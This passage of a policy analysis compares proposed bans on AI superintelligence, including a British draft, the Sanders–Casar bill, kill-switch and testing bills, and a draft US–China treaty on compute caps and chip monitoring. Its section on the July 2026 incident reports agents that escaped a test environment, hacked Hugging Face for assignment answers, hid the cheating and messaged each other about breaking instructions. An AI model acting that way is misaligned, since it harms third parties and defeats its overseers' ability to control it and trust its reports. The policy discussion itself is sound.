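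ControlAI's definition of superintelligence does not depend on human intelligence. The American bill covers systems that exceed human cognitive ability as well as those able to destroy or disempower humanity, as Cappelletti reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). ControlAI's test avoids an argument about how to compare a machine's intelligence with a person's, and it relies on a kind of harm that judges know from other security laws. But it doesn't match the ordinary meaning of "superintelligence". The definition might cover an adaptive program that was good only at breaking into military networks, but it would exclude a system that surpassed every scientist and posed no threat to the authorities.

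The definition also depends on what a system can do rather than what it is likely to do, so a developer could not escape the ban by showing that its superintelligence reliably obeyed instructions. The draft has no expiry date and no procedure for lifting the ban once scientists agree that development is safe, which makes it stricter in this respect than the Statement on Superintelligence.

### Resources, skills and accelerants

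Most of the draft concerns precursors. The home secretary would have to make regulations covering at least the following, and could add to each list.

| Precursor | What the regulations must include | What the draft does about it |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | Compute | Makes suppliers record who uses it |
| Skill | Cyberattack, manipulating people, acquiring money, developing high-risk technology | Makes developers take precautions against improving it |
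| Accelerant | Automated AI research | Makes it a crime to pursue it |

The draft defines "compute" as the capacity of AI chips, not the number of operations used to train a model, and sets no threshold or cap. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would break no rule on size if it improved none of the four skills, while a run a thousand times smaller could be criminal if it made a model much better at hacking. This approach lets ControlAI avoid a threshold that would become outdated, but it is harder for developers, who can only estimate in advance what a model will have learned by the end of a run.

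The four skills count only if a system can exercise them "independently". A system can still meet this test if a person's involvement is nominal, or if the person only supplies access or carries out the system's directions. "High-risk technology" covers chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, as well as other weapons, vehicles and robots that can cause physical harm. The definition of manipulation excludes persuading people to express an opinion if the European Convention on Human Rights protects that expression.

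Developers would have to follow precautions that the home secretary prescribes. They would have to filter their training data, ensure that training does not reward the four skills, and manage any ability likely to carry over into one of them. This last duty could be very broad, because a model that understands software well enough to repair it will usually be better at finding ways to break in. Before making the rules, the home secretary would have to publish an assessment setting out the threats they address and the evidence that the rules are adequate and no wider than necessary, and then review it at least every six months.

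### The ban on automated AI research

Clause 14 would make automated AI research a crime. Prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that the researchers wanted superintelligence or that their work came close to it. The penalties would be the same as for developing superintelligence.

The draft distinguishes a coding assistant from an automated laboratory by whether AI systems carry out a substantial part of the research with "material autonomy". AI systems have material autonomy if they determine or materially influence the research's aims, designs or methods, and no human has specified or approved these before each material stage. This research includes choosing hypotheses, designing and training models, generating training data, setting rewards and designing AI chips.

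An engineer who asks an AI assistant for five possible experiments, picks two and tells it to write the code is probably acting lawfully, because a human has approved the design. If the engineer leaves a team of AI agents to pick experiments, run them over a weekend and train a new model on the best results, clause 14 applies. Cases between these two depend largely on what counts as a "material stage". A laboratory might also employ someone to approve a long list of AI-written plans each morning without reading them properly. The draft's definition of the four skills disregards human participation that is "nominal or perfunctory", but its definition of automated research doesn't repeat those words. A court might read them in, but it would be safer for the drafters to add them.

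The ban would affect work already under way. The government's AI Security Institute warned, in a letter that Burnham had published on 30 November, that companies are "now using AI to build their next models", as Self reported in *Burnham* (2026). Companies will differ in how much of that work a human approves stage by stage.

### Recklessness and its presumption

Under clause 7, a person commits an offence by intentionally trying to develop superintelligence or to "facilitate" its development. Facilitating includes any activity designed to materially improve one of the four skills. It is no defence that the work was meant to be beneficial, followed a voluntary safety code, or was a sideline to other research. A security company could therefore commit an offence by training an AI to break into its clients' networks, with their permission, to find weak points.

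Developers of general-purpose models rarely set out to make a better hacker, and for them the second half of the clause matters more. It covers anyone who acts with reckless disregard for the risk of developing or facilitating superintelligence. Prosecutors would normally need to establish two things:

1. There was a substantial risk that the activity could develop or facilitate superintelligence.
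2. The person failed to consider that risk properly, or went ahead anyway, where a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would not have done so.

Clause 8 makes the first of these much easier to prove. If the work materially improved one of the four skills, the court presumes that the substantial risk existed. An improvement is "material" if an expert in evaluating AI would call it a meaningful increase. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on more mathematics and code, and an evaluator finds that it can now break into twice as many test networks as the previous version. The court would presume the substantial risk, and the prosecution would not have to show that anyone was close to building a superintelligence.

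The court can also presume the second element if the company broke the prescribed precautions in a way connected with the risk, unless there is evidence to the contrary. The company could present evidence of further precautions it took, but only if they were meant to prevent superintelligence. Measures for safely managing a superintelligence after it exists would not count.

New frontier models tend to be better than old ones at cyberattack, so most frontier training in Britain would risk triggering the presumption. A company could still defend itself by showing that it had acted reasonably, but it would have to prepare that defence before each large run. Supporters of a ban may welcome this, since the draft is meant to stop companies from approaching superintelligence by small steps. But a company developing an ordinary commercial model would face a serious legal risk that depends on an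 expert's opinion of what is "meaningful".

### Monitoring, inspections and penalties

The home secretary could designate companies that supply AI computing as regulated providers, starting with the largest. Each would keep a register of its customers, recording how much computing they use and, as far as the provider knows, what they use it for. The government could ask for the register at any time and would receive regular reports on the provider's total capacity. Any supplier, designated or not, would have to report any customer it suspected of breaking the act. Customers wouldn't need a licence to rent chips.

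Inspectors could carry out "challenge inspections", a term from arms control, at business premises. They could copy records and require the company to let them test its AI systems. They could also order staff not to watch the tests or keep the detailed results, which would make it harder for a developer to train the next model to pass. The government could carry out these inspections if a company has monitoring duties under the act, or if there are reasonable grounds to suspect one of the main offences.

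Two further powers would let the home secretary stop work without going to court first. A suspension notice requires a reasonable belief that someone has broken the act or is likely to. An emergency direction doesn't require a suspected breach, only that one of the four skills in a company's system has reached, or is approaching, a level that poses a material risk to national security. The direction can last six months, and the home secretary can renew it after reviewing the case and giving Parliament reasons, so it would amount to a moratorium for that company.

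Individuals who develop, deploy or operate a superintelligence could go to prison for life. Companies could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. A company with a turnover of £5 billion could be fined up to £500 million, plus up to about £685,000 for each day the offence continues. The maximum fines in the EU and California are much lower. After a conviction, the court would also have to confiscate the relevant models, code and hardware, and normally order their destruction.

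An employee who was partly responsible for a company's offence would also be guilty. They would have a defence only if they could show that they did not intend to take part, could not reasonably have known that they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. The draft protects whistleblowers and people who report accidental breaches. It also binds the Crown, so unlike the EU's AI Act, it has no general exemption for military or intelligence laboratories.

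### The duty to seek a worldwide ban

Part 5 of the draft would make a campaign demand a legal duty of the home secretary, who "must seek to secure" an international agreement whose main purpose is to prohibit superintelligence everywhere and to monitor and restrict its precursors. The agreement should include inspection and enforcement, allow other states to join later, and let its members take measures, which the draft does not specify, to induce non-parties to join.

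Britain would have to convene or co-convene at least one ministerial meeting in each half of the year. It would also have to work with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The home secretary would report to Parliament once a year on the risks abroad and the steps taken to negotiate. The first report would set out the government's negotiating objectives and assess where talks could take place. Separately, the government would need plans in case someone, in Britain or elsewhere, develops a superintelligence, and would have to rehearse them every six months.

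How much these duties achieve depends on the minister's commitment. A government that disliked the policy could comply by holding two short meetings a year and reporting that they had gone badly. Courts are unlikely to rule on whether a minister negotiated hard enough. But the annual reports would give MPs a fixed occasion to question the minister.

The draft puts little economic pressure on other countries. It doesn't close the British market to companies that pursue superintelligence elsewhere. It also has no trigger clause, so the act would come into force three months after royal assent, whatever other countries had done by then.

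### A London company with a training run abroad

Clause 38 limits the ban's reach beyond Britain by confining the offences to activities carried out in the United Kingdom. Suppose a London company with 200 researchers rents 20,000 chips in Norway and plans a training run there that would be an offence in Britain. All the computation happens in Norway, while the researchers design the model, write the code and supervise the run from London.

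The law would probably still apply to the company. Under the draft, an activity takes place in the United Kingdom if a substantial part of its "technical, computational, operational or organisational steps" does, and only the computational steps have moved abroad.

Now suppose the company moves all 200 researchers to a subsidiary in Oslo. The London board approves the budget every quarter and can cancel the project. The clause lists funding decisions and the power to end a project as signs of control, but it uses them to decide whether a person controlled activities *in the United Kingdom*, and the research is now in Norway. Prosecutors would have to argue that the board's decisions are themselves a substantial part of the organisational steps. The company would reply that four budget meetings a year are not a substantial part, and would point to the exemption for activities carried out wholly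 abroad. That exemption doesn't quite fit, because some decisions were made in London. A court would have to decide, but the company's chances look much better than when it had moved only the chips.

The clause works better against foreign companies that direct work in Britain. If an American parent company directs prohibited research at a laboratory in London, the parent is treated as acting in Britain and can be prosecuted along with the laboratory. This would matter to Google, whose AI division, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London. A developer whose people and chips are all in California commits no offence under the draft, even if it sells its ordinary models to British customers.

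### The government's refusal and the sponsors' replies

The government rejected the bill on the day Sobel introduced it. It said that a ban was not the "right approach" but that it was exploring narrower action on risks to national security (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). It had not settled on an alternative. When asked about AI legislation in the Lords in July, a minister had pointed to the AI Security Institute and a planned "regulation for growth" bill. By October, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), ministers were presenting Britain as a leader on AI regulation while struggling to agree how far the rules should go.

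Labour's Jonathan Reynolds has objected that no single country could pass such a law. Parliament can ban an activity in Britain, but the objection is stronger if it is about how well the ban would work. Clause 38 lets a determined company leave, and the draft does nothing to stop a superintelligence built in another country from harming people in Britain. This is an example of the wider argument that restraint in one place moves development to another.

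The bill's sponsors argue that some country has to go first, though they don't claim that a British ban would be enough. They think Britain will have an unusually good opportunity in 2027, when it takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of major economies. The 70 signatories asked Burnham to use the presidency to pursue an international agreement and build "a coalition of the willing". Sobel has argued that every delay in starting talks makes the threat harder to control.

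Sobel also argues for a ban at home, whatever other countries do. In the Commons speech on 8 September, Sobel said that a superintelligence developed in Britain would be like "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". This is a reason not to host one, but it is a weaker answer to Reynolds, because a system able to overpower the British state from a data centre in Leeds could presumably do so from one in Texas. Protection therefore depends mostly on a treaty, and the domestic ban is valuable mainly if it helps to bring one about.

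Burnham has since moved closer to the sponsors' view of the danger, but not to their view of the remedy. On 30 November the prime minister told a Commons committee that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", at which AI could improve itself without human direction. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced a new cabinet committee on AI and a plan to seek a "Manchester Compact" during the G20 presidency. The compact would have four guardrails: humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

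So the signatories are getting the G20 initiative they asked for, but without the ban. A compact along these lines would resemble the reporting and testing laws already in force elsewhere. Its first principle is that humans must always keep control. If governments took this literally, it would rule out a system that could defeat the authorities, but none of the four guardrails forbids building one.

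The AI Security Institute's letter gives some support to each side. Its leaders wrote that there is "no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. They added that clear signs of companies achieving recursive self-improvement might appear only once it was under way. If so, a government that waits for developers to report the danger may act too late, which is an argument for prohibiting automated AI research in advance, as clause 14 does. But the institute also described itself as "highly uncertain" about where the current course leads, and much of what it knows comes from working with the companies. Burnham is offering them the institute's help with independent evaluations, which they might be less willing to accept if the results could be used to prosecute their staff.

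One advantage of the G20 over the coalition of the willing that the signatories proposed is that it includes both the United States and China. But it works by consensus, so Burnham needs the agreement of a president who has rejected international control of AI.

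## The United States' Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently outlaw superintelligence in the United States and halt work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced it on 3 September 2026 and released the text on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

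Sanders first sought to restrict data centres, an input to AI development. In March, he introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. The September bill, S. 5493, goes much further. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on milder rules. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse in early January unless both chambers pass it first.

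### A pause, then a licence

According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the pause would start immediately and cover systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is roughly the same, so a training run that a developer must report in Europe would be illegal in the United States during the pause.

The pause would end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The president could therefore prolong the pause by leaving senior posts empty, or shorten it by filling them quickly and issuing lenient rules.

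After that, developers and sellers of advanced AI would have to obtain a charter from the department. They would have to submit their plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports. The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence.

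People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution. The British draft has harsher penalties for individuals, with life sentences, but would only fine companies.

The bill would also make it American policy to prevent superintelligence everywhere, through international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls. The new department would work with the State Department to pursue the agreements. ControlAI's draft gives British ministers a similar duty but little to bargain with. The United States has more bargaining power because it can restrict who buys the chips that Nvidia and other American companies design.

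### The July 2026 incident

The sponsors' most striking evidence comes from OpenAI, which disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models had escaped a testing environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, an AI platform company. OpenAI called this an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

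The models were running as more than a thousand agents, copies that each work on a task with little supervision. Axios reports that during a safety exercise, the agents hacked Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment. They tried to hide the cheating and acknowledged in messages to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

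The Sanders–Casar bill restricts the development and internal use of AI models as well as their sale. The incident in which agents broke into a company for test answers supports this feature, though it was far less serious than overthrowing a government. The break-in began during OpenAI's own testing, so a law that applied only once a model went on sale would not have covered it.

The sponsors also cite the companies' promises. Meta and OpenAI said in 2025 that they would stop development if they could not make a model safe, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. Sanders and Casar say that none of them has taken meaningful steps to fulfill these promises. The bill would replace the promises with a legal duty.

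### Whether current models already qualify

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short summary of Sanders and Casar's plan, defines superintelligence as AI whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The definition includes any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. It also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by undermining the US government.

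The text that the sponsors unveiled on 23 September seems to set a higher threshold than the summary. Stan describes its definition as covering a system that outperforms humans in most domains or tasks, and Fortune also uses the word "exceeds". A model that only equals people at many things would meet the summary's wording but not the later version's, which requires surpassing them at most things.

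Both versions leave open which humans to compare the system with. Suppose a model beats a typical adult at 85 of 100 kinds of intellectual work and the best specialists at 20. Compared with the typical adult, the model is a superintelligence under either wording. Compared with the specialists, it fails the "most" test, and lawyers could dispute whether 20 kinds of work are a "broad range".

On the day Sanders and Casar announced the bill, OpenAI released its model Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI roughly equal to human reasoning across a broad range of tasks. Matching the best experts in every field is a harder standard, and even the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), who expects very fast progress, doesn't think AI has met it yet. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*,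 he expects AI to do so by 2030 and thinks 2027 is plausible.

The strongest models of late 2026 probably meet the summary's definition if they are compared with an ordinary person, but probably meet neither definition if they are compared with the best experts. American courts tend to resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, which supports a comparison with the best experts. Writing the comparison into the bill would be safer. Otherwise, the permanent ban and the order to destroy superintelligence could apply to a model that a company already sells, when the sponsors apparently meant only to pause its successors. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and has spoken hopefully of medical breakthroughs.

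### Six precursor traits

The bill's ban on precursors is broader than its ban on superintelligence. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical analysis in the libertarian magazine Reason, explains that the bill defines a precursor characteristic as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that showed any of them.

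The list includes a system's capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, get around restrictions and hack into computers, help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans, and modify its own functions. Current models have some of these capacities. The July agents hacked into another company, and good chatbots can write convincing lies on request. The sponsors said in September that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw the leading companies' current systems.

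That conclusion is hard to avoid for hacking, but for AI research it depends on what counts as automation. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported that by August 2026 AI systems were completing 26% of its internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. But the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan warns against treating delegated tasks as an automated process. He expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, which is hard to specify and therefore hard to delegate.

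If Narayanan is right, nobody has yet automated what the bill calls "the process" of AI research. Prosecutors could still argue that AI greatly accelerates it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that progress on well-specified tasks at Anthropic was roughly twice as fast as in an earlier period, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Reason considers "automate" the easier charge to prove and "greatly" debatable. But great acceleration may well be easier to prove, because METR's estimate is better evidence than an argument about where a process begins and ends.

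The word "possess" could also cover people who have never trained a model. If a freely downloadable model can hack into computers, a student with a copy on a laptop possesses a prohibited system.

Under the British draft, a developer could comply by having a person approve each material stage of the research, whatever the AI could do. The American bill bans the capacity itself, even if the developer never uses it. If regulators can test for the capacity, the American rule is easier to enforce because they don't have to reconstruct who approved what. However, it leaves a developer with no lawful way to keep a model that has the capacity.

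### A ban defined by its outcome

Campaigners often ask for a ban on AI that could cause human extinction. A lawyer who has worked for technology companies objects that nobody can enforce a ban that describes only an outcome. Companies will tell their in-house counsel to find a way around the final wording, and counsel can always argue that their system would never lead to extinction. The lawyer wants campaigners to name the compute thresholds and precursor capabilities they would prohibit.

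The federal assault weapons ban of 1994 is an example of such a list. It named particular guns, described others by their features, and restricted magazines that held more than ten rounds. A court could apply these criteria without predicting what anyone would do with the gun. But a precise list that is easy to enforce can still miss the danger. Some of the features had more to do with a rifle's military look than its power, and more powerful hunting rifles stayed legal.

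There is a case for keeping the outcome in the law as well, because nobody knows how to build a superintelligence yet and any list of routes will omit some. Governments that feared superintelligence as much as the spread of nuclear weapons might forbid the known routes and any discovered later, and might not let a company's lawyers argue about the wording. This could work between governments, which can answer evasion with sanctions or force. But a court that may imprison an engineer for 20 years needs a more exact rule, and American judges can strike down a criminal law that doesn't give people fair notice of what it forbids.

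The Sanders–Casar bill partly meets the lawyer's objection. Its pause depends on a count of operations (10²⁵), which a developer can calculate in advance. Its listed traits are harder to apply, because "greatly accelerate" and "deceive" need a test and a passing score. The general phrase "could lead to" is little better than a ban on the outcome, since almost any improvement in reasoning could lead to superintelligence. Developers would have fairer notice if the listed traits were the whole definition and the new department could add to them by rule.

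Like the American bill, ControlAI's British draft starts from an outcome, but its presumption of risk depends on measurable gains in four named skills. An evaluator can give the old and new models the same hacking tests and compare the results, though experts may disagree about how large a gain must be. The British draft therefore gives a court more guidance on capabilities than the American bill does, but it lacks that bill's clearest provision, a compute threshold.

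### Federal testing and a power to stop

Two narrower bills would create some of what a ban needs. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would require the energy secretary to set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI. According to BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, the programme would examine systems' capabilities, their potential for autonomous behaviour and the risk that they are approaching superintelligence. It would run for seven years unless Congress renewed it.

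Developers would have to take part in the Department of Energy's testing program before deploying an advanced system, and give the department information on request, including code and model weights (the trained parameters). The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. A ban could use the program's testers and their access to models, because someone has to determine whether a model has a forbidden trait. The department would be a sensible choice to run the testing, as its laboratories already do secret work on nuclear weapons. However, only one of the 28 members of the Senate Commerce Committee, which received the bill on 29 September 2025, has cosponsored it.

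Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The bill would require developers to be able to cut off users, halt a model's operations and shut it down completely. In an emergency, the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The department could also choose a milder response, such as throttling a model's capabilities or limiting access.

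The bill generally covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. If an hour on an H100 chip costs $2, $100 million buys 50 million hours, or about 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations, which is a little above California's threshold. If the price of computing halves, the number of operations needed to reach the bill's threshold doubles without an amendment.

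A company that ignored a shutdown order could face fines of up to $20 million a day. At that maximum, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would owe a full year's revenue after 25 days. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue would owe $7.3 billion after a year, or about 15% of its revenue, so the largest developers might choose to pay the fines and keep operating.

For campaigners, the Kill Switch Act would provide tested shutdown controls and officials with the authority to use them. Developers would also have to report certain incidents and preserve model weights and operating records for investigators. None of this would have helped during the nearly two weeks when OpenAI had not noticed the July breach. The government needs someone watching a dangerous system in order to stop it, and the Hawley–Blumenthal testers could help with this if Congress also gave them access before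 deployment.

The two bills would still let developers train larger models. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which two House members introduced the day Sanders and Casar announced their proposal, would require even less. It would have a federal standards agency publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely, according to Common Dreams.

ControlAI and the AI Policy Network both support the Kill Switch Act. Mark Beall, the AI Policy Network's president, says that "brakes are the reason cars go fast" and expects shutdown controls to earn AI enough trust to expand. ControlAI, by contrast, wants a ban on the most advanced form of AI.

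### Pausing without China

At the United Nations in September, President Trump said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was leading China "by a lot". He also proposed using "superintelligence" as a name for AI in general, because "artificial" made it sound fake.

Roll Call reports that some people, including in the tech industry, object to a mandatory US pause without an international agreement. Their objection is that Chinese developers would carry on while American ones stopped. Casar replied that leaving safety to voluntary commitments, based on each company's own tolerance for risk, "is not how this works in any other industry". This is a good argument for regulation, but it doesn't answer the objection.

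Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If a superintelligence would obey whoever built it, that is a reason to reject the pause, because the United States could lose a decisive advantage in that time. If nobody could control it, there would be no advantage to lose, and a pause would at least allow some time for talks, which export controls might extend. But the American pause would begin whatever China did, so negotiators could not offer it in exchange for a Chinese one and could only threaten to end it.

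President Xi Jinping was visiting Washington when the sponsors unveiled the bill, and Sanders urged Trump to seek an agreement with him on limits, including a ban on superintelligence. The Alliance for Secure AI also wants a deal with China, and its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, had called for an "enforceable, verifiable" one three weeks earlier. Steinhauser praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but did not endorse their ban, saying that "a more measured approach is necessary". The Alliance does support the Kill Switch Act, which does not go as far.

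Some employees of the leading AI companies back the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking personally, told the Associated Press that the most likely outcome of the current course is "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Their support weakens the claim that only outsiders want to stop development, though a few signatures are little evidence of what most of their colleagues think.

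### A smaller ban for the next Congress

Since the midterm elections, Casar has been promoting a narrower measure. In early November he posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement), then said on a podcast that a "skinny bill" against it would be a priority in the new Congress and might attract some Republicans. Narayanan, who doubts that superintelligence is close, also thinks a fully closed loop, in which AI improves AI without people, is an easier target for regulation than compute thresholds or superintelligence itself.

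The skinny bill would need a better definition of recursive self-improvement than its sponsor has offered. When asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the September bill, which, according to Reason, mentions the term once and never defines it. If the new bill forbids only self-improvement that involves no people, a company could probably avoid the ban by keeping one employee to approve the results. If it borrows the phrase "greatly accelerate", it may prohibit much of what the leading companies already do, and the Republicans Casar hopes to win over would be voting for something close to the original pause.

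## A draft international agreement and the talks between the United States and China

For a worldwide ban to work, governments would need to find the world's AI chips, check how their owners use them and deal with countries that refuse to join. A fifteen-article draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets out how governments might do this. It was first published in November 2025, and a version appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026. The American and Chinese governments, which would lead the agreement, have so far agreed only on a dialogue about AI, a channel for reporting incidents and, by the American account, a promise to keep humans involved in military decisions.

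### One training run under the draft

The draft bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would therefore prohibit a new run as large as the one that produced DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024. Scher and colleagues put that run at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the cap. A run of that size is below the thresholds in California and New York and below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so today it would be subject to at most the EU's ordinary duties for general-purpose models.

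People could keep using DeepSeek-V3. The authors counted between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them, so a recall would not work. The draft instead sets a lower cap of 10²³ FLOP on post-training, the further training a model receives after its first long run. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by training V3 further, and the authors put R1's total at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The estimates for the two models are rounded, but they suggest that the extra training went well over the cap.

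A company's training run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a tenth the size of DeepSeek-V3's, would fall in the monitored band. Before the run, the company's government would have to give a new international agency, the Coalition Technical Body, the training code, access to the data and an estimate of the compute. An American and a Chinese inspector at the data centre would then check that the code used only techniques on an approved list, and each would have to approve the run in writing. During the run, the agency could ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if the model's abilities looked worrying.

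This is a licence that either of two regulators can refuse. It would also require American companies to show their training code to Chinese officials, and Chinese companies to show theirs to American officials, which both governments now try hard to prevent. A companion text from If Anyone Builds It, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is easier on developers because a run in the monitored band may go ahead if the agency has not responded within 30 days, although the agency can extend the deadline.

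The draft defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond humans that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The draft presumes that any training run that breaks the limits without authorisation is aimed at superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to show that the developer was close to building it. The agency could still authorise larger runs for purposes it considered safe, such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety testing, unless the United States or China vetoed them.

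### Finding the chips

A compute cap is only enforceable if inspectors know where the computing happens. Under the draft, any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility its government had declared to the agency. Each country would have 120 days to submit a register of these clusters, listing the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where possible, serial numbers, and would have to update it at least every 90 days. Before moving any chips, the country would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. Owners could keep their chips and run existing models on them, but some would have to move small clusters into larger data centres and use them remotely.

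The limit of 16 is based on how long a cluster would need to break the training rules. Scher and colleagues assume the chips run at about half their maximum speed.

| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | When officials should have registered the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | about 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
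| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

Each cluster's registration deadline falls at roughly the time a secret training run on it would reach the cap, except for the largest clusters, which are the easiest to find. This timetable doesn't quite fit the draft's Article V, which gives countries 120 days to register every cluster above the limit. The authors expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be hard to find, so two years is more realistic than 120 days.

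Inspectors would know from registration where the chips were, but would still need to check what they were being used for. The agency could station inspectors on site, install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and heat, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. With the methods of 2025, training needed much faster connections between chips than inference (running a finished model). If inspectors fitted slow network cables, a data centre could go on serving chatbot users but would struggle to train a new model. Reinforcement learning makes this restriction less effective, because much of its computing consists of generating attempts, which looks much like inference. If the agency could not tell permitted from forbidden work, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

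The authors hope that chips will eventually report on themselves. They cite an estimate that secure mechanisms for this would take two to five years to develop, and they knew of little progress in the year after it was published.

One of the draft's assumptions is now outdated. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not seem capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer just by running. A year later, AI systems were doing part of Anthropic's research with only high-level supervision. If models already in use can do AI research, inspectors need to know what those models are working on as well as whether anyone is training a new one. Scher and colleagues concede that the use of existing models is much harder to verify and would require more invasive controls. They also warned that delay would make monitoring harder, and events have since supported this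 warning.

### Why chips, and where the control is weak

Chips are a better target than software because they are physical and only a few companies can make the best ones. Besides TSMC and ASML, two or three companies dominate the production of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Large data centres are also harder to hide than a stolen copy of a model, which fits on a few hard drives. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts, not counting cooling, and the power lines show up in satellite images. According to the paper, intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s.

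Under Article VI of the draft, inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The most important factories are in Taiwan, which could not easily sign the agreement because China claims it and most governments do not recognise it as a state. The paper suggests copying the arrangement for international nuclear inspections, which Taiwan accepts although it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

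Controls on future production do not cover chips that have already disappeared. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 of them in one data centre could reach the draft's cap in about three hours. China also makes some AI chips of its own, which foreign governments cannot withhold.

The United States already uses its position in the supply chain for a different purpose, to restrict Chinese companies' access to computing power. Export controls on shipments had not stopped Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* by the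 law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost access to rented chips entirely.

This rule serves America's rivalry with China and is not a step toward a ban. It leaves American developers free to train models of any size. The day after the rule took effect, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

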